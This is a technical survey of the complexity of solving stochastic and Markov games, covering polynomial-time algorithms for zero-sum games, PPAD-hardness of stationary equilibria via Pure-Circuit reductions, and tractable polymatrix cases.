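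A polynomial-time algorithm followed in November. On the 24th OpenAI released its algorithm for linear programming, which contains a search method called extremal prices, and Lu and colleagues adapted the method to contractions. The points at which the search evaluates $f$ act as prices in a market, and the traders are "experts", each of which represents a guess about the position of $x^*$ in a few coordinates. The experts start with equal wealth. Each evaluation produces a direction for every coordinate, and experts gain or lose wealth according to whether the directions agree with their guesses. The prices are found by minimising a wealth-weighted sum of the experts' potential gains, which ensures that total wealth never grows. If the search kept failing, experts with correct guesses would keep gaining wealth until they owned more than the total, so the search must succeed within a bounded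 number of evaluations. There are exponentially many experts, but the algorithm can handle them in a polynomial number of groups.

The result is a lemma about maps that never increase distances in the maximum norm. A point that such a map moves by at most $2^{-q}$ can be computed in time polynomial in $d$ and $q$. If the map is a contraction, the fixed point itself can be located in time polynomial in $d$, $q$ and the number of bits of $1-\gamma$. Lu and colleagues use the lemma in an algorithm for games without chance vertices, but it also applies directly to Shapley's operator.

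- Approximating the values of a simultaneous-move discounted game takes polynomial time, even when the discount factor and the accuracy are given in binary. Membership in UEOPL had suggested only that the problem was easier than finding general Nash equilibria.
- Turn-based discounted games have exact polynomial-time solutions. Optimal values are fractions with polynomially many digits, so a sufficiently accurate approximation singles out optimal actions.
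- Simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games with chance vertices are in P, by the Andersson–Miltersen equivalences.

Kalai (2026), in a blog post of 28 November titled *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, likewise lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among recent advances. Dorfman and Zwick call the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games a major open problem, and Asadi and Chatterjee, writing in November, describe simple stochastic games in similar terms. These descriptions were accurate for decades but are now out of date. The recovery problems that Dorfman and Zwick proved equivalent to solving a mean-payoff game are therefore all in P as well.

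*Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) showed that deciding whether a semidefinite program has a solution is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games. This reduction is no longer evidence that the semidefinite problem is hard.

Value iteration and strategy iteration are still useful in practice. The bound on the number of evaluations in the extremal-price method grows like $d^{60}$, which is $10^{60}$ for a game with ten states.

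### Removing chance vertices one at a time

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the length of the input may still need more arithmetic operations when the rewards have more digits. The main theorem of Lu and colleagues gives an algorithm without this dependence for mean-payoff games with few chance vertices. On a graph of size $N$ with $k$ chance vertices, it finds exact values and optimal policies in $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, regardless of how large the rewards or how small the probabilities are.

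For $k = 0$, the algorithm first solves a discounted game. It keeps a policy for each player. Max's policy guarantees at least a vector of values $L$, and Min's policy limits Max to at most a vector $U$, so the true values lie between the two. In each round, the algorithm solves a fixed-point problem centred halfway between $L$ and $U$, with changes clipped to a quarter of the largest remaining gap. It then updates both policies, and the gap falls by at least half.

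The gap reaches exactly zero after polynomially many rounds, even if the rewards have many digits. Halving alone would not guarantee this, but every possible gap is a combination, with small integer coefficients, of the same short list of numbers. The nonzero combinations fall into polynomially many clusters, each containing values of similar size. A gap that keeps halving can stay in each cluster for only polynomially many rounds.

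Mean-payoff games without chance vertices therefore have a strongly polynomial algorithm. Parity games have one too, because a well-known reduction turns them into mean-payoff games with huge rewards. The winner of a parity game depends on the largest priority that play visits infinitely often. The best earlier algorithms for parity games took quasipolynomial time. Verification software uses these games to check programs against logical specifications.

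The algorithm then adds chance vertices one at a time. Suppose it can already solve games with $k-1$ of them. To solve a game with $k$, it replaces one chance vertex with a dead end worth an unknown amount $x$. The correct $x$ equals the discounted average over the vertex's original successors, including the rewards on the way. The average is above $x$ when $x$ is too small and below $x$ when $x$ is too large. Binary search could therefore find the correct value, but the number of steps would depend on the number of digits in the answer.

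The algorithm runs the solver for $k-1$ chance vertices with the correct $x$ left as an unknown. Every number in the run then has the form $px + q$, and the solver needs only the signs of these numbers to make its comparisons. The sign of $px + q$ depends on whether the correct $x$ lies above or below $-q/p$, and solving the game once with $x = -q/p$ determines which. Each comparison therefore requires one full run of the simpler solver, so each additional chance vertex roughly squares the running time. This repeated squaring produces the $2^k$ in the exponent.

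The last step goes from discounted back to mean payoffs by choosing a discount factor so close to 1 that policies optimal for it stay optimal for every larger discount factor. This factor may have to be exponentially close to 1 even with one player and one chance vertex, so the discounted solver's running time must not depend on it.

When $k$ grows with the size of the game, $N^{O(2^k)}$ is no longer polynomial, and the contraction method is faster on rational inputs. It is still not known whether there is a strongly polynomial algorithm for games with an unlimited number of chance vertices.

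### Simultaneous moves without a discount

The new methods also have a limit on the other side, because Max may have no optimal policy. In one such game, Max repeatedly chooses Wait or Run while Min chooses Hold or Throw. Max loses if Run meets Throw, the round repeats if Wait meets Hold, and Max wins otherwise. If Max runs with probability 0.01 in each round, Min can do no better than throw at once, and Max wins with probability 0.99. Smaller positive probabilities bring Max's chance of winning closer to 1, so the value is 1, but no policy achieves it. If Max never runs, Min can hold forever and Max never wins, and if Max runs with positive probability in some round, Min can hold until the first such round and then throw, which gives Max a positive probability of losing.

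In larger games of this kind, nearly optimal stationary policies may need probabilities on the scale of $2^{-2^n}$ for $n$ states. For $n = 10$ this is around $10^{-308}$. Writing out such a policy takes exponential space, so the usual approach of guessing a policy and checking it fails. Asadi and Chatterjee note that for mean payoffs, even nearly optimal strategies may need unlimited memory. A discounted game can approximate the values, but only if $1-\gamma$ is doubly exponentially small. Since that number has exponentially many bits, an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of bits still takes exponential time in $n$.

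Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński claimed in 2004 that deciding approximate values in reachability games is in NP and coNP when the error is fixed. Etessami and Yannakakis found a mistake in the proof, and later proofs relied on an NP oracle to check a guessed solution. Asadi and Chatterjee have now proved the result without the oracle, for both reachability and mean payoffs, with the error as part of the input. They also show that the search problem is in TFNP, the class of problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. No polynomial-time algorithm is known.

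They strengthened the lower bound for exact values in these games from square-root-sum-hardness to PosSLP-hardness. PosSLP asks whether the result of a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 1, is positive. Repeated squaring lets a short sequence produce an integer with exponentially many digits, so computing the result directly takes too long. Their upper bound places the exact problem in both ∃ℝ and its complement class. ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

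## Why stationary equilibria of general-sum games are hard to compute

The zero-sum algorithms all depend on each state having a single value. With general-sum rewards, a state may not have a single value, even in turn-based games, because players can break ties in different ways. If two actions are equally good for Max in a zero-sum game, they are equally good for Min too, so it doesn't matter which one Max chooses. In a general-sum game, how one player breaks a tie can greatly affect another player's payoff.

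### A two-state game that value iteration cannot solve

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, built a two-state game with a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. Each can keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other state.

| State and action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
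|---|---|---|---|
| 1, keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send, because player 1 then gets a reward of 3 at every step in state 2. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send too, to get the reward of 3 from player 1's next send. Against a player 2 who sends, however, player 1 does better by keeping, and player 2's best reply to that is to keep as well, which returns to the first case.

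The players therefore have to randomise. Player 1 will do so only if keeping and sending are worth the same. Keeping for ever is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4, so state 1 must be worth 4 to player 1. Sending is worth three quarters of the value of state 2, so state 2 must be worth 16/3. In state 2, player 1 gets 3 + ¾ · 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and ¾ · 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. These average to 16/3 only if player 2 sends with probability 5/12. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3. This is the only stationary equilibrium.

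Player 2's probability of 5/12 keeps player 1 indifferent but doesn't benefit player 2, who is indifferent between its own actions. Value iteration can't find such a probability because it works with Q values, where $Q_i(s,a)$ is player $i$'s reward for action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of the next state. In this equilibrium, both of player 1's actions in state 1 have a Q value of 4, as do both of player 2's in state 2, so any mixture is optimal according to these values.

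The Q values of both players together don't determine the equilibrium either. Suppose two of player 1's rewards change, so that player 1 earns 0.25 for sending and 3.25 when player 2 keeps. In the new equilibrium, player 2 sends with probability 1/2, and state 2 is worth 5 to player 1. All eight Q values stay the same, since 0.25 + ¾ · 5 = 4 and 3.25 + ¾ · 5 = 7. A rule that uses only Q values must give the same answer for both games, so it gets at least one wrong. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every two-player, two-state game of this type, there is another with the same Q values but a different equilibrium.

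Value iteration on the original game, starting from zero, never converges. Player 1's best actions in the first five rounds are keep, send, send, keep, keep, and player 2's are keep, keep, send, send, keep. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that these choices eventually repeat, and that playing the repeating sequence is a nonstationary equilibrium. In their experiments on random turn-based games, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of cases. With simultaneous moves it reached one about 99% of the time, while on 26% of the largest games none of the update rules they tried found a stationary equilibrium. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring the equilibrium to be stationary, and these results don't rule out a better algorithm that could overcome it.

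### Approximate equilibria are in PPAD

Fink proved that a stationary equilibrium exists, but his proof gives no method for finding one. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate one is in PPAD, even if the allowed error is exponentially small. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford also proved PPAD membership, in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022).

Deng and colleagues work directly with the action probabilities in each state. Treating the whole Markov game as a single matrix game whose actions are deterministic policies would create exponentially many actions.

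1. For each player, state and action, compute how much the player would gain by always taking that action in that state and changing nothing else. Add the positive gains to the current probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. This defines a map $f$ from policy profiles to policy profiles.
2. A profile is a fixed point of $f$ exactly when no player can gain by a change in one state. This is enough for a perfect equilibrium, because each player faces a Markov decision process. If single-state changes gain at most $\epsilon$, no change of policy gains more than $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
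3. Lay a fine grid over the policy profiles and give each grid point a label, namely the player, state and action whose probability $f$ reduces most. The grid divides the space into small simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles.
4. Look for a simplex whose corners carry the labels of all of one player's actions in one state. Near such a simplex $f$ barely moves anything. Each of those actions is the most reduced one at some corner, but the changes in one state must add to zero, so even the largest reduction is close to zero.

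A path-following method of van der Laan and Talman links the simplices into lines. From any simplex one can quickly compute the next and the previous one, and every end other than the known start is a simplex of the required kind. Finding any one of these ends is the end-of-line problem that defines PPAD. Finding the end of the line that begins at the known start is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP.

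Membership does not provide a practical algorithm. For the two-state game above and an accuracy of 0.01, the formula in the proof requires a grid with about $4 \times 10^{15}$ steps in each direction.

The other half of PPAD-completeness is hardness, which carries over from matrix games because a Markov game with one state and $\gamma = 0$ is a matrix game. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves hardness even for two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and each row and column has at most three nonzero payoffs. If each row and column has at most two, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium.

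Hardness results for one-state games, however, leave open whether a moderately accurate equilibrium of a two-player Markov game is hard to find. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved hardness for exponentially small errors, and Chen, Deng and Teng then extended it to errors that shrink polynomially with the size of the game. For a fixed error $\epsilon$, such as 0.01, two-player matrix games have a quasipolynomial algorithm. In some approximate equilibrium, each player chooses uniformly from a list of about $\log m / \epsilon^2$ of their $m$ actions, so the algorithm can try all such lists.

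### Two players who take turns

Daskalakis and colleagues closed the gap using games that look much easier than matrix games, since only one player chooses in each state. Their theorems concern two-player games with discount factor $\gamma = 1/2$, rewards between −1 and 1, and payoffs multiplied by $1-\gamma$. $S$ is the number of states, and $\epsilon$ and $c$ are positive constants that do not depend on the game.

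| Stationary target | Gap allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect Nash equilibrium in turn-based games, perfect CCE in general | $\epsilon$ in every state | PPAD-hard |
| Nash equilibrium in turn-based games, CCE in general, averaged over starting states | $c/S$ | PPAD-hard |
| The same, averaged over starting states | $\epsilon$ | PPAD-hard if the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture holds |

The hardness results for CCE are surprising because linear programming finds a CCE of a matrix game in polynomial time, with any number of players. They follow from the Nash results for turn-based games, where only the controlling player's action affects the rewards and the next state. Given any stationary joint policy, we can replace the joint distribution in each state with independent choices that have the same marginals. This doesn't change the distribution of the controller's action, so every player's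 payoff stays the same. The payoff from a deviation also stays the same, because the other players' actions have the same distributions in the states they control. The new policy therefore has the same gap and no correlation, so an algorithm for stationary CCE would also give stationary Nash equilibria in turn-based games.

A shared signal helps in a matrix game because it coordinates choices that the players make at the same time. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses at a time, and a stationary policy cannot use the signal from one step to coordinate with a choice at a later step. The linear program used for matrix games also fails, because it requires payoffs to be linear in the joint distribution. In a Markov game, payoffs involve products of probabilities from all the states that play may pass through.

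Hardness also holds for discount factors above 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.9$, making every move lead to a dead end without rewards with probability 4/9 lowers the effective discount to 0.9 · 5/9 = 1/2. This shrinks the normalised payoffs, and the gap for which the proof works, by a factor of five.

Learning a stationary CCE in polynomial time is at least as hard as computing one, because anyone with a full model of a game could simulate it and run the learning algorithm on the simulation. This hardness concerns computation time and sets no lower limit on the number of samples. It also does not apply to nonstationary CCE, which Daskalakis and colleagues show how to learn in polynomial time.

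### When a few states may go wrong

The allowed gap in the table is $c/S$ because the gap is an average over starting states. If all $S$ states are equally likely starting points, an average gain of at most $c/S$ means that no state has a gain above $c$, so the perfect case applies. A constant bound on the average is much weaker, because it allows large gains in a small fraction of the states.

The hardness proofs encode a circuit in the game, so these bad states correspond to gates that fail. Proving hardness for a constant average gap requires circuits that are hard to satisfy even when a small fraction of the gates may fail. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) that such circuits exist. Their conjecture is about generalized circuits, whose gates add, subtract, scale and compare numbers between 0 and 1, and whose wires may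 form loops. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture in the form that, for some constants $\tau$ and $\delta$, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction $\delta$ of the gates to within an error of $\tau$.

The name refers to the PCP theorem for NP. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof, which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places because any wrong proof contains many errors. The known proofs of the theorem combine an outer and an inner verifier, and *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* identified an obstacle to adapting these proofs to PPAD. The inner verifiers handle discrete constraints, whereas the PPAD problems known at the time had continuous ones. The paper therefore asked for a PPAD-complete problem with discrete constraints. Pure-Circuit, which has only three possible values at each node,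 came seven years later, and *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) uses it to state an equivalent version of the conjecture.

The theorem in the last row of the table depends on this conjecture. Papers from October 2026, such as *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models*, still assume it to prove their own constant-error results.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which one player alone controls the transitions. It proves that computing a stationary CCE in these games is PPAD-hard in the perfect case, and in the averaged case for gaps that shrink polynomially. For a constant average gap, its hardness theorem assumes the same conjecture.

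The circuit problem is hard only if the fraction of gates that may fail is small. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) computes fractions above which particular versions of the problem have polynomial-time algorithms. A sufficiently loose average guarantee may therefore be easy to achieve.

### From logic gates to a game

In the original proof, Daskalakis and colleagues turn each gate of a generalized circuit into a few states with two actions each, and read the probability of action 1 as the value on a wire. Joining these groups of states directly gives a game with a different player in every state. Reducing the number of players to two requires an elaborate colouring argument, because a reward that makes one gate work can stop another from working.

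Hansen and Nie found a much simpler proof, which starts from Pure-Circuit, the problem of giving each node of a circuit the value 0, 1 or ⊥ (undecided) so that every gate is satisfied.

- A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- An OR gate outputs 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one input is 1.
- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. It copies an input of 0 or 1 to both outputs. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

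In all other cases the output is free. Without PURIFY gates the problem would be trivial, since one could set every node to ⊥.

Take a circuit with three nodes. A NOT gate leads from $u$ to $v$, and a PURIFY gate leads from $v$ back to $u$ and to a third node $w$. If $u$ were 0, $v$ would be 1 and the PURIFY gate would make $u$ equal to 1. Setting $u = 1$ gives a similar contradiction, so $u$ is ⊥. Node $v$ must be ⊥ too, since any other value would be copied to $u$. The PURIFY gate then requires $w$ to be 0 or 1.

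Hansen and Nie build the game by making each node a state whose owner picks 0 or 1. Let $p_u$ be the probability of picking 1 in state $u$. They read $p_u$ as 0 if it is at most $l \approx 0.049$, as 1 if it is at least $r \approx 0.931$, and as ⊥ in between. The owner of a node state earns nothing in that state, but picking 1 gives the other player a reward of 1. Because the discount factor is 1/2 and payoffs are normalised, a reward of 1 in the next step is worth 1/4.

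For the NOT gate, suppose that player 2 owns the input $u$ and player 1 owns the output $v$. In $v$, action 0 leads to $u$. Action 1 leads to an auxiliary state that pays player 1 a fixed reward $\rho$, after which play ends in a loop without rewards. The two actions are worth

$$V_0 \in \left[\tfrac14 p_u,\ \tfrac14 p_u + \tfrac1{12}\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_1 = \tfrac14 \rho .$$

The $\tfrac1{12}$ accounts for player 1's possible rewards after $u$. The players alternate, and player 1 earns rewards only in player 2's states, so these later rewards can add at most $\tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots = \tfrac1{12}$.

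Suppose that $p_u \le l$, so the input reads 0 and the output should read 1. If player 1 picked 1 with probability below $r$, switching to action 1 would gain more than $(1-r)(V_1 - V_0)$. Suppose instead that $p_u \ge r$, so the output should read 0. If player 1 picked 1 with probability above $l$, switching to action 0 would gain more than $l(V_0 - V_1)$. Neither failure can occur in an $\epsilon$-equilibrium if these gains are at least $\epsilon$, which is true when

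$$l + \tfrac13 + \frac{4\epsilon}{1-r} \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; r - \frac{4\epsilon}{l} .$$

At $\epsilon = 0.0005$, for example, $\rho = 0.6$ satisfies both inequalities. Player 1's self-interest then makes the gate work.

The other gates use the same idea. For an OR gate, action 1 leads to one of the two inputs, each with probability 1/2, and action 0 leads to a fixed reward. For a PURIFY gate, each output has its own state in which action 1 leads to the input and action 0 leads to a fixed reward, which is different for each output (for instance, 0.88 and 0.44). An input probability in the middle may be near one player's cut-off and leave that player's choice unclear, but it cannot be near both cut-offs, so at least one output is 0 or 1.

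The game for the three-node circuit is small enough to solve by hand. Player 1 owns $u$ and $w$, with fixed rewards of 0.88 and 0.44, and player 2 owns $v$, with $\rho = 0.6$.

- In $u$, action 0 is worth 0.22 to player 1. Action 1 leads to $v$ and is worth the same only if $v$ is worth 0.44. From $v$, player 1 gets 0.5 if player 2 picks 1, and 0.11 if player 2 picks 0 and play returns to $u$. So player 2 picks 1 with probability 11/13, about 0.85.
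- In $v$, action 1 is worth 0.15 to player 2. Action 0 leads to $u$, which must therefore be worth 0.3. It is worth 0.575 if player 1 picks 1 and nothing otherwise, so player 1 picks 1 with probability 12/23, about 0.52.
- In $w$, action 1 is worth 0.22 to player 1 and action 0 only 0.11, so player 1 always picks 1.

These probabilities correspond to ⊥ for $u$ and $v$ and 1 for $w$, which solves the circuit. No other stationary equilibrium exists. If player 2 picked 1 more often, player 1 would always pick 1 in $u$, and player 2 would then want to pick 0. If player 2 picked 1 less often, player 1 would always pick 0 in $u$, and player 2 would then want to pick 1.

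Two players are enough for hardness because Pure-Circuit remains PPAD-complete when the nodes form two groups and every gate connects one group with the other, so each player can control one group. The rewards don't conflict, since picking 1 in a node state always gives the other player the same reward, however many gates use that node as input.

The construction works for every $\epsilon$ below

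$$\frac{3 - 2\sqrt2}{288} \approx 0.0006 .$$

The OR gate sets this limit because each input reaches the player with probability only 1/2, which shrinks the difference between the payoffs that should produce a 0 and those that should produce a 1. The theorem covers perfect equilibria of games with rewards between 0 and 1, at most two actions per state and strictly alternating players. Earlier proofs showed hardness for some unspecified constant. Hansen and Nie consider 0.0006 still quite small, and their theorem does not settle whether a gap of, say, 0.01 is easier to reach in these games.

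### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

Hansen and Nie proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium in a two-player turn-based game is in PPAD. The exact problem is therefore PPAD-complete, like the approximate one.

PPAD corresponds to fixed points of piecewise linear maps, so the proof has to avoid multiplying unknowns. But a player's value in a state the opponent controls is an average of the player's values for each action, weighted by the opponent's action probabilities, and both the values and the probabilities are unknown. Hansen and Nie avoid these products by leaving out the probabilities and searching only for state values. In a state that player 1 controls, player 1's value is that of the best action. Player 2's value can be any number between the lowest and the highest that player 1's best actions would give player 2. A piecewise linear map can express these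 rules. Given a fixed point of the map, linear programming finds action probabilities that produce the values.

In the game of Zinkevich and colleagues, both of player 2's actions are optimal in state 2, so this rule allows any value from 3 to 7 for player 1. The fixed point gives 16/3. Mixing 7 and 3 produces that average only if player 2 sends with probability 5/12, so the state values determine player 2's policy even though the Q values alone do not.

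The argument fails with three players because one player's mixture must then produce the right values for both of the others, and values chosen separately from their ranges may require different mixtures. No other argument could extend the result, because Hansen and Nie constructed three-player games with rational rewards whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational.

In these games, the players stand in a ring and take turns to pass or stop. Stopping pays the player who stops 1 and ends the game. Each player would like the next player to stop but not the one after that. After discounting, these outcomes are worth $H > 1$ and $L < 1$ to the player who passed, on a scale where stopping immediately is worth 1. No player can always pass or always stop in equilibrium, and all three must pass with the same probability $x$, which satisfies

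$$1 = (1-x)H + x(1-x)L + \tfrac18 x^2 .$$

The last term covers the case in which both of the others pass as well and the player faces the same choice again. This is a quadratic equation, and for any positive integer $a$ one can choose rational $H$ and $L$ so that its solution contains $\sqrt a$. For $a = 2$, $H = 233/7$ and $L = -170/7$ give

$$x = \frac{1612 - 252\sqrt2}{1367} \approx 0.919 .$$

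Adding a fourth player to these games makes it possible to compare a sum of square roots with a threshold. Player 4 chooses once between a fixed payment and entering a randomly selected ring game, where player 4's payoff depends on who stops. The expected payoff in the ring game for $a_i$ has the form $\tfrac12(p_i + q_i \sqrt{a_i})$ with rational $p_i$ and $q_i$. Hansen and Nie select that game with probability proportional to $1/q_i$, so entering is better than a suitable fixed payment exactly when $\sqrt{a_1} + \dots + \sqrt{a_n}$ exceeds the threshold. The comparison can therefore be decided from player 4's equilibrium choice, which makes finding exact stationary equilibria with four players square-root-sum-hard, even in turn-based games. The exact problem is in FIXP for any number of players, but whether it is FIXP-hard for three or more players taking turns is unknown. Computing approximate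 equilibria is in PPAD.

### What the hardness rests on

The hardness results rule out fast algorithms only if PPAD is hard, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, every PPAD problem would be easy because its solutions are easy to check, but P ≠ NP would not by itself make PPAD hard. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

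The cryptographic evidence for PPAD's hardness has since grown. Besides Learning with Errors, the works cited in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* derive it from repeated squaring modulo a composite number and, in 2026, from SIS, another lattice problem.

None of this depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which fell in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each. It said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is

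$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $m$ clauses. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, although they may still be true. Those for stationary equilibria never used it.

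For matrix games, a separate assumption matters, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, the end-of-line problem takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the two programs that describe the graph and the tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by powers of $\log n$. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that, if the hypothesis holds, the quasipolynomial algorithm for two-player matrix games is nearly the best possible. Specifically, the hypothesis implies that for some constant gap, no algorithm can solve all $m \times m$ games in time $m^{(\log m)^{1-\xi}}$, for any fixed $\xi$ between 0 and 1.

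The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute this assumption. One can write the end-of-line problem as a 3-SAT formula with roughly $n$ variables, which the OpenAI algorithm solves slightly faster than $2^{n}$. But the exponent shrinks only by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, and the tilde allows for that. (Leaving constants aside, the factor is close to 1 for a million variables.) Without the tilde, the assumption would now be false. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (October 2026) still uses the version with the tilde as an unproved hypothesis. Some other recent lower bounds, such as those in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), assume both this hypothesis and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

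The hardness result for turn-based Markov games is stronger than the one for matrix games and needs no such hypothesis. A quasipolynomial algorithm for finding perfect stationary equilibria with a gap of 0.0005 would give a quasipolynomial algorithm for every problem in PPAD, including finding exact equilibria of two-player matrix games.

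## Multi-player games whose structure makes Nash equilibria tractable

The hardness proofs for stationary equilibria allow the players' rewards to conflict in arbitrary ways. Several classes of games restrict the rewards and transitions enough that a fast algorithm exists, and some of these classes allow any number of players.

The algorithms described as fast here run in time polynomial in either $\log(1/\epsilon)$ or $1/\epsilon$. Reducing the gap $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.000001 triples $\log(1/\epsilon)$, but it multiplies $1/\epsilon^2$ by $10^8$ and $1/\epsilon^6$ by $10^{24}$. Many of the bounds also depend on how much probability the starting distribution gives to each state.

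### Zero-sum games on networks

In a polymatrix game, each player occupies a node of a network and plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour, using the same action in all of them. Player $i$'s reward is the sum

$$r_i(s, \boldsymbol a) = \sum_{j} r_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j)$$

over the neighbours $j$. The game as a whole is zero-sum, but the game between two particular neighbours need not be.

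Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, add the condition that in each state, only one player's action may affect the next state. This controller can differ from state to state. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, also allow the controller to be chosen at random, with probabilities that depend only on the state. They prove that with more than two players, no other transitions keep the payoffs pairwise once the discounted value of the next state is added to the rewards.

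These conditions help because they make the players' marginals of any CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Let $\sigma$ be a CCE in Markov policies with gap $\epsilon$ in an $n$-player game. Suppose each player $k$ ignores the shared signal and randomises independently with $\pi_k$, the player's own marginal of $\sigma$. Then $\pi$ is an $n\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, for the following reasons.

1. A player who deviates from $\sigma$ ignores the signal. The deviator's expected reward is a sum over neighbours, so it depends on each neighbour's marginal but not on how the neighbours' actions are correlated. The next state depends on one controller's action, so again only a marginal matters. Player $k$ therefore faces the same Markov decision process against $\sigma_{-k}$ as against $\pi_{-k}$, and
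$$V_k^{\dagger, \pi_{-k}} = V_k^{\dagger, \sigma_{-k}} \le V_k^{\sigma} + \epsilon .$$
2. Rewards add to zero, so $\sum_k V_k^\sigma = \sum_k V_k^\pi = 0$. Adding up the inequalities gives $\sum_k \big(V_k^{\dagger, \pi_{-k}} - V_k^{\pi}\big) \le n\epsilon$.
3. No term of this sum is negative, because a player can always keep $\pi_k$. So each player's gain is at most $n\epsilon$.

The proof also works when the controller is chosen at random, because the next-state probabilities are then an average of terms that each involve one player's action. (Park and colleagues state a larger factor, $(n+1)/(1-\gamma)$.) With two players, no control condition is necessary, because a player who deviates faces only one opponent, so there is no correlation between opponents' actions.

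With three players, the collapse can fail when two of them jointly control the transitions. In an example from Kalogiannis and Panageas, with rewards multiplied by 20 here, Players 1 and 2 each choose Take or Pass, and Take earns 1. If both take in the first round, each loses 10 in the second. Otherwise they get the same choice again. Player 3 has no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' total reward.

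Suppose a shared signal selects exactly one of the two players to take in each round, with equal probability. Each then earns 1 on average. A player who ignores the signal can earn at most 1, by passing and then taking, so this is a CCE with gap zero. If each player instead takes independently with probability 1/2 in each round, both take in the first round a quarter of the time, and each earns −1.625 on average. Passing and then taking still earns 1, so the marginals are far from a Nash equilibrium. The proof fails at step 1 for player 3, whose payoff is −2 under the signal but 3.25 under independent play.

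Kalogiannis and Panageas left open whether another efficient algorithm could work without the control condition. A short reduction shows that none can for polynomially small gaps, unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. The reduction starts from any two-player general-sum matrix game and makes each pair of actions lead to its own state, where players 1 and 2 receive their payoffs from the matrix and player 3 receives the negative of their total. The rewards are therefore zero-sum, and they are pairwise because they are constant in each state. But any Nash equilibrium of this two-step game contains a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game.

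When the control condition holds, one approach is to compute a nonstationary CCE with the algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues and take its marginals. Kalogiannis and Panageas obtain a running time polynomial in the number of players, the horizon, the numbers of states and of actions per player, and $1/\epsilon$. Park and colleagues instead work backwards from the last step and solve a zero-sum polymatrix game in each state. The number of iterations depends on the solver. An optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well, needs about $1/\epsilon$ iterations, while ordinary no-regret learning needs about $1/\epsilon^2$. Two methods that Park and colleagues analyse for the convergence of their final policies need $1/\epsilon^4$ and $1/\epsilon^6$ iterations, and the second bound also contains $H^{19}$.

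With a full model, none of these solvers is necessary. Let $Q_i$ be player $i$'s payoffs in one state, including the value of the next step, and consider

$$\min_{\pi,\, w} \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge Q_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) \ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i .$$

Because payoffs are pairwise, the constraints are linear in the players' probabilities, so this is a linear program. The objective is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Park and colleagues proved that errors at different steps simply add up, so an accuracy of $\epsilon/H$ in each state is enough. The total time is then polynomial in $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

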